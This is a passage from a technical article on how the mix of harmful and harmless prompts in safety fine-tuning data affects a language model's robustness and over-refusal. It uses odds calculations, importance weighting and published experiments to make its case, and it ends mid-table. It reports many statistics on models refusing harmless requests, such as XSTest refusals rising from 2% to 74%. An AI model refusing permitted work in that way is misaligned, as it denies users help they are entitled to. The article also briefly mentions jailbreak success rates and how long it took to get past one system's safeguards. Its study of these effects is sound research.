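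General knowledge hardly suffered, although Qwen's score on an easy science test fell from 0.862 to 0.816. Compliance on *XSTest*, the over-refusal benchmark, fell by about 30% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. The target distribution is probably part of the cause. It is restricted to harmful outputs, so it contains no harmless answers that could teach a model which alarming-sounding requests to answer. The penalty for drift uses ordinary conversations, which contain few such requests. The team could recover compliance by adjusting the training settings, and when compliance was close to the original Llama's, their model was still about as robust as those trained with earlier methods.

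### The worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation avoids choosing one target. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions the model might face and trains for the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The set can contain small alterations of each input, as in adversarial training, or different mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture is always a single group, because the loss on a mixture is an average of the groups' losses and can't exceed the largest of them. The developer needs a group label on every training example, but doesn't need to estimate frequency or harm.

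Suppose the chatbot mishandles 2% of everyday requests, 20% of borderline ones (by refusing them), 10% of spyware requests and 5% of pathogen requests. Borderline prompts get all the weight until their failure rate drops to 10%, when spyware begins to count too. The column in the first table therefore holds only for one set of failure rates. It also treats all failures alike. If the developer includes severity in the loss by multiplying each rate by the harm used earlier, pathogens score 5,000 and spyware 100, so pathogens get all the weight.

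In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that training a network to do better on its worst group can fail when the network memorises its training data. In one task, telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On the other two tasks, worst-group training at standard settings barely helped, because the networks had fitted even the rare examples almost perfectly and there were no errors left to put weight on. When the team added strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 84.6%, with an average of 96.6%. Across the three tasks, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average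 accuracy fell by at most a few points. These were small classifiers, but large models memorise too, so giving more weight to the same few pathogen examples may do little once a model has memorised them.

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ must also be chosen carefully. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set makes a model prepare for implausible cases. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that conservatism in a robust version of DPO, the preference-tuning method, can reduce average usefulness. A robust model is also protected only against the shifts its developer thought to include. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty to train reasoning, which would not separate prompts about spyware from prompts about pathogens.

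Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose something milder for developers who fine-tune a model and want to keep its safety training. The usual practice is to limit the average worsening on a safety dataset. But if 4% of the examples worsen by 2 units and the rest don't change, the average is only 0.08. They instead limit the share of examples that worsen by more than a threshold $\tau$:

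$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha,$$

with $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=5\%$ in their main experiments. This still depends on the mix. Under the harmful-outputs target, pathogen requests make up 1% of the data, so the model could get much worse on all of them and stay within the limit.

### A list of hazards with minimum counts

A developer can also list hazard categories $K$ and require at least $m$ examples of each, so that $n_i \ge m$ for every $i$ in $K$. China's rules for generative AI set such minimums for test questions. In the invented case, the developer wants 10,000 examples, requires at least 2,000 each for spyware and pathogens, and fills the remaining 6,000 places from recent traffic. The developer doesn't need to estimate how common or harmful the hazards are, and an outsider can check the result by counting. But borderline prompts, such as a question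 about bleach, get only 0.5% of the data because the developer doesn't think to list them as hazards.

The evidence for equal counts per harm category is modest. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a few safety examples, picked either at random or equally from each harm category. With 150 safety examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.32 for equal sampling and 1.48 for random sampling, compared with 2.37 for no safety data. With 500 examples, both methods scored 0.64, so balance seems to matter most when examples are scarce. The category definitions came from the same earlier work as the test prompts, which may favour equal sampling a little, though a second benchmark showed much the same pattern.

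Unequal numbers of training examples may leave a model less protected against some categories of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that the computation attacks needed against a safety-trained Qwen model varied roughly fivefold across categories, with harassment well protected and cybercrime poorly protected. It suggests that training data is a likely cause, because safety datasets contain over three times as many examples of some categories as of others. However, equal numbers would not guarantee equal protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that categories with few benign uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block them without refusing much legitimate work. Cybercrime may need more examples because it shares most of its methods with ordinary security testing.

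### How users, models and attackers move the target

All five targets assume that the developer knows roughly what the model will face. That is hard to know for a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The same model may serve a pharmacy, where a question about lethal doses is routine, and a school, where it is alarming. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, studied an early version of this problem, in which a model is trained on many topics and the developer doesn't know which ones it will be used on. They trained the model to do well on the worst mixture of topics that overlapped enough with the training data. When that data combined reviews and news, the model's perplexity on reviews (a measure of its uncertainty about the next word) was 5.5 points lower than with standard training. For safety, though, the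 right answer to the same question can also vary between uses, and no mixture of topics captures that.

Traffic also responds to the model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models that change what they predict, as when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which can itself make default more likely. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that a model with parameters $\theta$ brings about, a developer would like an equilibrium

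$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

in which the model is the best one for the requests it attracts. Logs come from $\mathcal{D}$ of the previous model instead.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) compares two hypothetical email-writing models. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the newer one writes better emails and succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the older. Impressed users bring the newer model harder work, so over two rounds its success rate is 81%, against 87% for the older one, even though it is the better model. Refusals could cause the opposite problem and make a model look better than it is. If a model wrongly refuses questions about medicines, people may stop asking it, and a target based on the next logs would then give less weight to the questions that would reveal the over-refusal.

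Attackers adapt on purpose, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as another case of the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours for another system released six months later. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harm were often much easier to find. Some of that protection came from separate monitoring software, so training data doesn't explain the whole difference.

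Attackers don't move freely between groups, which weakens this argument for worst-group training. Someone who wants to read a partner's messages will try another wording or another language. They have no use for a pathogen, even if the model guards poorly against requests for one. A more realistic worst case therefore varies the phrasing within each harm, which is roughly what Hu and colleagues did.

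### Traffic or harm as the anchor

The argument for matching safety data to traffic is that a developer can check the match. Kaur shows that a perfect record on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another unless some assumption links the two, since the failures may lie in cases the test almost never samples. Sampling a dataset from logs provides such a link, at least to recent use, and developers already rely on it when they replay old conversations on new models. Traffic also includes the people harmed by over-refusal, and using it doesn't require guessing how bad a catastrophe would be.

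The case for anchoring on harm is that the worst outcomes come from requests that rarely appear in logs. In the invented example, spyware and pathogen requests make up 0.1% of traffic but 65% of the potential harm. A developer who waits for such requests to become common in the logs will act too late. Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap with real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection exists.

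The two arguments are mostly about different parts of the data, so a developer can accept both. Traffic is a good guide to the requests a model should answer, and harm to those it should refuse. Borderline prompts need an allowance of their own, because they are rare in traffic and usually missing from hazard lists. This gives a target of the form

$$T = \lambda_H H + \lambda_B B + (1-\lambda_H-\lambda_B)\,P,$$

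where $P$ is recent traffic, $B$ a set of borderline prompts, and $H$ a hazard list with many natural phrasings of each request. The formula leaves $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_B$ open. They depend on how many needless refusals a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and on how much a change in the mix actually changes what the model does.

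## What oversampling harmful prompts does to a model's decisions

Adding harmful prompts to a training mix can make a model more cautious about some requests without changing its answers to most others. The effect on a request depends on whether its wording settles the right answer. Distinguishing two ways that training data can differ from real use helps explain why. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) define both for medical predictions learned from patient data in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*.

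In covariate shift, some inputs are more common in training than in use, but the right answer to each input stays the same. If $x$ is a request and $y$ the right kind of answer, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't. When class frequencies change, a whole class, such as harmful requests, becomes more common, but the mix of requests within each class stays the same, so $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't.

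### Requests whose wording settles the answer

A model should answer a request for a pancake recipe and refuse one for a nerve agent, however often people send either. If a developer oversamples nerve agent requests, that is covariate shift. Training tries to minimise the average loss

$$\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\, L_x(a_x),$$

where $a_x$ is the model's answer to request $x$ and $L_x(a_x)$ measures how bad that answer is. A model flexible enough to choose every $a_x$ separately reaches the minimum by giving the best answer to each request. The best answer doesn't depend on the size of $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, provided it isn't zero, so the skew does no harm.

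*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats ordinary unweighted training on the skewed data by more than a constant factor, provided the family of models contains the true relationship between inputs and answers.

A less flexible model has to compromise. A filter that only checks whether a prompt contains the word "kill" must treat "kill a process" and "kill my neighbour" alike, so its decision depends on which kind is more common in its training data. Dockès and colleagues show the difference flexibility makes, using data from UK Biobank volunteers. They trained models on 90,000 people to predict who smokes, then tested them on 9,000 people with a different spread of ages. Giving more weight to training examples of the ages common in the test group helped a simple linear model but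 made a more flexible one worse.

Large language models can tell the two "kill" prompts apart, so covariate shift alone is a weak reason to expect them to over-refuse. But they have to learn the distinction first. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. In the early and middle phases of training, the model's probability of refusing even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" reached about 10%. Their explanation is that refusals can spread to clearly harmless prompts because training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model's parameters affect its outputs on the two prompts.

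### Requests whose wording leaves the intent open

With a request such as how to open a locked car, no amount of flexibility lets a model tell the owner from a thief, so the best it can do is judge the odds. Let $H$ mean that a request is harmful and $\bar H$ that it is harmless. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\bar H \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid \bar H)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}.$$

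The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the wording is of harmful requests than of harmless ones. If each class looks the same inside and outside training, this factor is the same in both places. Only the second factor changes, so oversampling multiplies the odds of harm for every prompt by

$$r = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(H)/P_{\text{train}}(\bar H)}{P_{\text{use}}(H)/P_{\text{use}}(\bar H)}.$$

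Suppose harmful prompts are 0.1% of use and 20% of the training data. The odds of harm are 1 to 999 in use and 1 to 4 in training, so $r = 999/4$, or about 250. A prompt with a 1% real chance of being harmful has real odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 250 gives about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 72%. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts.

| Real chance of harm | Chance of harm in the training data | More likely in training |
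|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.25% | Harmless |
| 0.1% | 20% | Harmless |
| 0.4% | 50% | Even |
| 1% | 72% | Harmful |
| 10% | 97% | Harmful |
| 90% | 99.96% | Harmful |

The skew changes how the model treats prompts with a real chance of harm between 0.4% and 50%, but not the prompts at either end of the table. A model that always gives its most likely kind of answer will refuse every prompt in that range. A model that samples its answers in proportion to their probability will refuse the 1% prompt about 72% of the time, although 99 in 100 people who send it mean no harm.

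The same effect has occurred in speech recognition. *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019) describes a model for several languages, including Hindi, Marathi and Kannada. When its developers sampled the smaller languages more often, errors fell in all but the two largest languages, where they rose by a relative 10–20%. The developers attributed this to the model becoming less likely to default to the dominant language when a recording was ambiguous. Oversampling no longer helped once they gave the model a label for the language. Similarly, telling a chatbot that it serves a pharmacy might resolve the ambiguity in many questions about doses, and the skew would then matter less.

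### The trade-off a mixing ratio implies

A model may be right to refuse a prompt with only a 1% chance of harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Cost-sensitive learning considers how bad each kind of error is, as well as how likely it is.

Let $c_h$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $c_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $p\,c_h$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_r$. Refusing is better when $p$ is above

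$$p^* = \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_h}.$$

In the hypothetical example, a model that refuses when a prompt has more than a 50% chance of being harmful at the training data's rate of harmful prompts will refuse when the chance is above about 0.4% at the real-world rate. Setting $p^*$ to 0.4% gives $c_h/c_r \approx 250$, so the skewed data leads to the same decisions as counting one harmful answer as about 250 times worse than one needless refusal.

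Elkan also proves the converse, which a developer can use to build a dataset for a chosen trade-off between the two kinds of error. To move the threshold from 50% to $p^*$, the developer multiplies the number of harmless examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. In the example, a million real requests contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. Dividing the number of harmless ones by 250 leaves about 4,000, so 20% of the resulting dataset is harmful.

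A developer who chooses 20% harmful prompts for coverage also accepts a trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals, perhaps without noticing. The size of the trade-off depends on both the training mix and the real share of harmful requests. If that share were 5% instead of 0.1%, the same training data would imply a ratio of less than 5.

The calculation also uses one ratio for every kind of harm, so help with spyware counts the same as help with a pathogen. A developer who wants to treat these harms differently can weight traffic by severity, which gives each harm its own threshold.

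### Where safety data breaks the assumptions

The 250-fold figure assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A pretrained model may not do this after a short round of fine-tuning, because its estimates also depend on pretraining. The calculation also allows only two responses, but developers also train models to give partial answers. For a prompt with a 1% chance of harm, a partial answer may be better than a full answer or a refusal.

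A less obvious assumption is that the training label follows the sender's intent. Annotators rarely know who sent a prompt. If they choose one answer for each wording, such as advising everyone with a locked car to call a locksmith, then how often harmful senders use that wording doesn't affect the label, and the case is covariate shift again. The annotators' guidelines then determine the policy. Frequencies do matter when a developer pairs all prompts from red-teamers with refusals and all prompts from ordinary logs with answers, because the same question can appear in both sets.

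Elkan's result also requires the mix of prompts within each class to be the same in training as in use, so a developer may change the number of harmless examples but not the mix among them. Real safety data violates this condition, sometimes to the user's benefit. Suppose borderline prompts are 1% of harmless requests in use but 25% of the harmless training examples. Borderline wording is then 25 times as common among harmless examples in training as in use, which cuts the factor for those prompts from 250 to 10. The model's estimate for the prompt with a 1% real chance of harm is now about 9%, and a model that picks its most likely response will answer it. This fits the finding in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) that harmless examples resembling the harmful ones limit over-refusal better than generic harmless examples do.

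Adversarial prompts can have the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of real harmful requests pose as research for a thriller, but 20% of the harmful training prompts do, because red-teamers often use this pretext. If the share of thriller requests among the harmless examples doesn't rise to match, the factor for thriller requests rises from 250 to about 2,500. The model then refuses novelists whenever the real chance of harm exceeds 0.04%. The overall mixing ratio is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a particular kind of request unless one also knows which harmless examples accompany the harmful ones.

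### Weighting the skew away

A developer might want thousands of harmful examples for coverage without such a low threshold for refusing. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which in theory restores the real odds of a harmful prompt. In the hypothetical case, it multiplies the loss on a harmful example by $0.001/0.2 = 0.005$ and the loss on a harmless one by $0.999/0.8 \approx 1.25$, a ratio of 1 to 250.

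Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks respond to such weights. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, they had no clear effect on that number. Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, and the results for different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

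The effect of the weights also faded on text, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, though, the model took over 100 epochs to settle. Flipping 5% of the labels in the photograph task didn't bring the effect back, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

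When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. A developer whose training data is skewed toward harmful prompts has a similar problem, so weighting may not correct that skew either. The result suggests that the decisions of a network trained for long enough depend largely on which distinct examples it has seen, and little on their weights. If so, 100,000 different harmful prompts would shift a model's decisions more than 1,000 prompts repeated a hundred times each.

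### Why the weights stop mattering

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Let the margin $m$ of an example be positive when the network classifies it correctly, and larger when the network does so more decisively. For the losses they study, the loss on a well-classified example behaves like $e^{-m}$. Giving that example a weight $w$ changes the loss to

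$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

which is the same as reducing its margin by $\ln w$. For a weight of 250, the reduction is about 5.5. That is a lot when margins are around 1. But once the network has classified every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing and 5.5 becomes negligible. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes then determine where it lies.

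For a linear classifier whose training data it can separate perfectly, Xu and colleagues bound how far the boundary's direction is from the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Up to a constant, the distance after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the width of the widest gap. The term $D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w)$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from an ideal set $p^*$ that concentrates on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not where it ends up. But the logarithm grows so slowly that going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so the weights can matter for a long time in practice.

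If no boundary separates the classes, the margins can't all keep growing, and Xu and colleagues show that weighting the training examples then permanently shifts a linear classifier's boundary. They also expect the weighting to matter when a developer stops training early or regularises strongly. Their experiments used only small artificial datasets and a network with five hidden units, so their results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a large model.

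### What carries over to language models

Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, far fewer than it took for the weights to lose their effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. Weights will probably have some effect, then, for a chatbot developer who makes only a few passes through the safety data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the early effect of weights in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training with weights and training without them eventually lead to the same result.

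Developers can't tell from the weights alone how strong the correction will be. A 250-fold weight might have nearly its full effect after one epoch and very little after fifty, and regularisation also changes the effect. Developers who repeat small datasets many times, as NVIDIA does in pretraining, may train on some examples so often that the weights start to lose their effect on them, while the rest of the mix is still far from that point.

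Language models also differ from image classifiers in ways that can either preserve or weaken the effect of weights. A model can't perfectly fit data in which the same prompt sometimes gets an answer and sometimes a refusal, so weights should keep their effect on exact duplicates. But most prompts in a large dataset have unique wording, and a big enough model can memorise a separate answer for each. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. It studies a case where weights are more useful, in which a developer retrains only a network's last layer and has few adjustable parameters relative to the data.

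*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating rare examples and weighting them, which are often treated as interchangeable, are equivalent when each training step uses the whole dataset, but not when it uses a small random batch, as in practice. With weighting, most batches contain few rare examples, and an occasional batch has a huge effect. In a translation task with 56 million Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 Romanian ones, updates varied much less in size with repetition than with weighting (a variance of 0.62 against 2.25). Repetition also made the model learn faster, but strong repetition led to overfitting on Romanian in a similar experiment. With enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out data.

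Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, ran the test closest to safety data. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models for 10 epochs to recognise threats, using 915 threatening texts and, in one version, 5,000 harmless ones. They then repeated the threatening texts until there were as many of them as harmless ones. The table shows two scores for that version. The F2 score rewards a model mainly for catching threats, and the F0.5 score mainly for avoiding false alarms.

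| Model | F2, original data | F2, threats repeated | F0.5, original data | F0.5, threats repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53.0 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 52.8 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.9 | 63.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 |

BERT, which is much smaller than the other models, caught more threats but raised more false alarms, as the class-frequency calculation predicts. Gemma and Llama 2 moved less in the same direction, while Mistral got worse on both measures. The test set had only about 90 threatening texts, so some of this is noise. The experiment also repeated existing threats instead of adding new ones, and Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that a large model may ignore that kind of change. The models only had to classify texts, whereas a chatbot has to write a reply. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because Lu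 and colleagues cite evidence that the first token largely determines whether a reply is a refusal.

### Correcting the output instead

Elkan recommended leaving the training data alone and accounting for the seriousness of each kind of mistake afterwards, when using the trained model's probabilities to make decisions. If the data is already skewed, dividing the model's odds of harm by 250 can correct for the skew. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) compared this kind of correction with retraining on a resampled dataset. They trained an image classifier on a version of the ImageNet collection in which some classes were much rarer than others, and tested it on equal numbers of each. Accuracy was 34.3% without correction, 37.3% with corrected outputs and 30.0% after retraining, although they ran the retraining only once.

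The correction requires the real share of harmful requests and well-calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 72% of the prompts to which the model assigns a 72% chance of being harmful are harmful, in data with the training mix. A chatbot doesn't normally report this probability, so the correction is easier to apply to a separate classifier that screens requests before the chatbot answers. The developer could then set different thresholds for a pharmacy and a school without retraining the classifier or the chatbot.

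## Experiments on safety data and over-refusal

If a model learns how likely prompts are to be harmful from its training mix, a larger share of harmful prompts should make it refuse more borderline ones. Experiments that change the share mostly support this. Adding safety examples without changing their share often has little effect, while the choice of harmless examples and the wording of the refusals can have large effects.

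### The number of safety examples

In an early test in 2023, Meta added safety data in steps to the training of its Llama 2 chat models while keeping the other training data fixed. The models became safer and still hardly ever refused ordinary requests, but they refused more borderline prompts. In the same year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues released Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a set of about 2,500 examples that pair red-team questions with safe answers written by GPT-3.5. According to Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, a little of this data made models much safer, but more than 2,000 examples increased over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues tried the approach on newer models, the two larger ones resisted over 90% of harmful prompts but refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

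These early tests added safety data to a fixed set of ordinary examples, so the amount of safety data and its share of the mix rose together. Li and colleagues report results that help separate the two. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3.1 8B model, which could follow instructions but had no safety training, on 2,400 random examples from a public safety dataset, and another copy on the whole dataset. They did the same with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The table shows the average share of harmless prompts that each model refused on five over-refusal benchmarks. TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core contain only harmful requests with safe answers, while WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts.

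| Dataset | Full size | Llama, 2,400 examples | Llama, full dataset | Qwen, 2,400 examples | Qwen, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 52.0% | 49.2% | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 47.8% | 50.7% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 36.8% | 28.5% | 33.2% | 28.5% |

Using eight to eleven times as many TRIDENT examples changed over-refusal by no more than five percentage points, and in one case lowered it. A likely reason is that the mixing ratio stayed the same, since this training stage used only safety examples, whether there were 2,400 or 26,000.

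In a finer search, the team trained the Llama model on 600 to 1,800 TRIDENT-Edge examples, in steps of 200. Unsafe answers fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, and most of that drop came by 1,000 examples. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. These rates are much lower than those in the table, probably because the search used gentler training settings and different test prompts. The search didn't reach 2,000 examples, so it doesn't contradict Bianchi's result.

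### The share of harmless examples

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, on the small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports an accidental discovery that the share of general data matters. The first round of safety fine-tuning used 50 harmful seed prompts, and general data made up about 49% of the mix. The next round used 465 seeds, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept general data at 200 examples. Its share fell to 10.6%, and the model refused 17 of 34 harmless test prompts, nearly double the earlier rate.

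They then increased the general data to 1,700 examples, which restored its share to about 49%. The number of refusals in the training data hadn't changed, but over-refusal fell to 8 prompts in 34. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. When the team added more examples of helping in such cases, over-refusal fell to 4 in 34.

To test the effect of general data's share on its own, the team kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping fixed and trained six models on mixes with 10% to 60% general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The models trained with up to 30% general data refused all 16 harmful test prompts, while those trained with more answered one or two.

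The rise at 60% is probably noise rather than a turning point, since refusals went from only two prompts to four. The released model had almost the same mix as the 50% run and also refused four. On a larger test of 184 harmless prompts, it refused 9.2% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%), so its true rate could be close to either figure. The drop from eleven refused prompts to two is less likely to be noise. However, the amount of general data grew with its share, from about 200 examples to about 1,800, so the later models also trained for longer.

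Li and colleagues also varied the number of harmless examples, which were prompts designed to sound dangerous. With 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and no harmless ones, over-refusal was 12% to 13%. Adding 600 harmless examples cut it to between 3.2% and 5.0%, and adding 1,400 instead cut it to between 1.0% and 1.8%. Unsafe answers stayed at or below 2%. With 600 harmless examples, over-refusal rose steadily as they added safety data, but with 1,400 harmless examples it showed no clear trend.

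The team settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless ones, which gave an over-refusal rate of 1.4%. That figure understates the problem because the harmless training examples and the test prompts came from the same generator. On the five outside benchmarks, the Llama model trained on this mix refused 27.7% of harmless prompts on average. A model trained on 2,400 safety examples alone refused 56.5%, and one trained on 2,400 harmless examples alone refused 18.1%. That last model, however, gave unsafe answers to 27.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 4.4% for the model trained on the mix.

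### Training on refusals alone

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of skew. They wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, each paired with a refusal. After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of such requests in a test set, up from 9.47%.

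The model also became much more cautious on other topics. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training prompts were political. On *XSTest*, refusals of safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

The team also trained models on political refusals plus about 5,000 general harmless prompts, with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself. This mix used about 32,000 refusals instead of 40,000. The table shows results after twelve passes, averaged over two training runs for each mix.

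| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks | Safe *XSTest* prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Political refusals and harmless examples | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

Harmless examples made up only about 13% of the mix, but they removed nearly all the over-refusal and most of the general safety gain. The model kept most of what it had learned about political manipulation. The improvement on other kinds of harm therefore seems to have come mainly from refusing anything suspicious, and a developer who wants protection against those harms would need to train on examples of them as well.

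Training only on attacks has a similar effect. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, purely on adversarial prompts. On one jailbreak benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2–3% for the larger model and from 20.1% to about 1% for the smaller. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84% for the larger model and from 14–22% to 90–94% for the smaller.

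Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose less, from about 5% to 32–36% and 44–55% respectively. A control run with the same amount of computation had at most a sixth of the effect on the jailbreak-like prompts, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the jump. Harmless users who write like attackers are affected most, which is consistent with the odds calculation for novelists and thriller plots.

### Safety data that makes a model less safe

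More safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers fine-tune a safety-trained model for a task such as mathematics or translation. This often weakens the model's refusals, and developers commonly mix in some safety data to counter the effect. The team added one safety example for every hundred task examples, roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in total, drawn at random from one of two public datasets. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over seven tasks.

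| Model | No safety data | 1% from BeaverTails | 1% from Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

The same mixing ratio nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate with one dataset and cut it by more than half with the other. BeaverTails deliberately includes both safe and unsafe answers, labeled by humans, so a random sample trains the model on some unsafe ones. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. Llama already refused this request, but the answer in the dataset starts to help.

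Removing such answers only partly solves the problem. When the team used software to pick out refusals and spread them evenly over the categories of harm, Llama's attack success rate with BeaverTails was 27.9%, still higher than with no safety data. The team's own method, which picks examples whose answer is much closer to a refusal than what the model would have written, lowered the rate to 13.7%.

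Zhang and colleagues also varied the mixing ratio while fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Increasing the amount of randomly sampled BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again, perhaps because the chosen examples covered too few kinds of harm. When safety improved, refusals on *XSTest* generally rose too.

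### Which harmless examples help

A developer can try to limit over-refusal by adding either ordinary harmless instructions or harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares the two. Its premise is that most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. For example, a request to break into a locked office filing cabinet and steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and retrieving papers, and a model trained to refuse the request may come to associate those words with refusal.

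The team used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt. The filing-cabinet request became a question about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. This produced 248 matched harmless examples, which the team compared with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The harmful training data was the same in both cases. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been undone.

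| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
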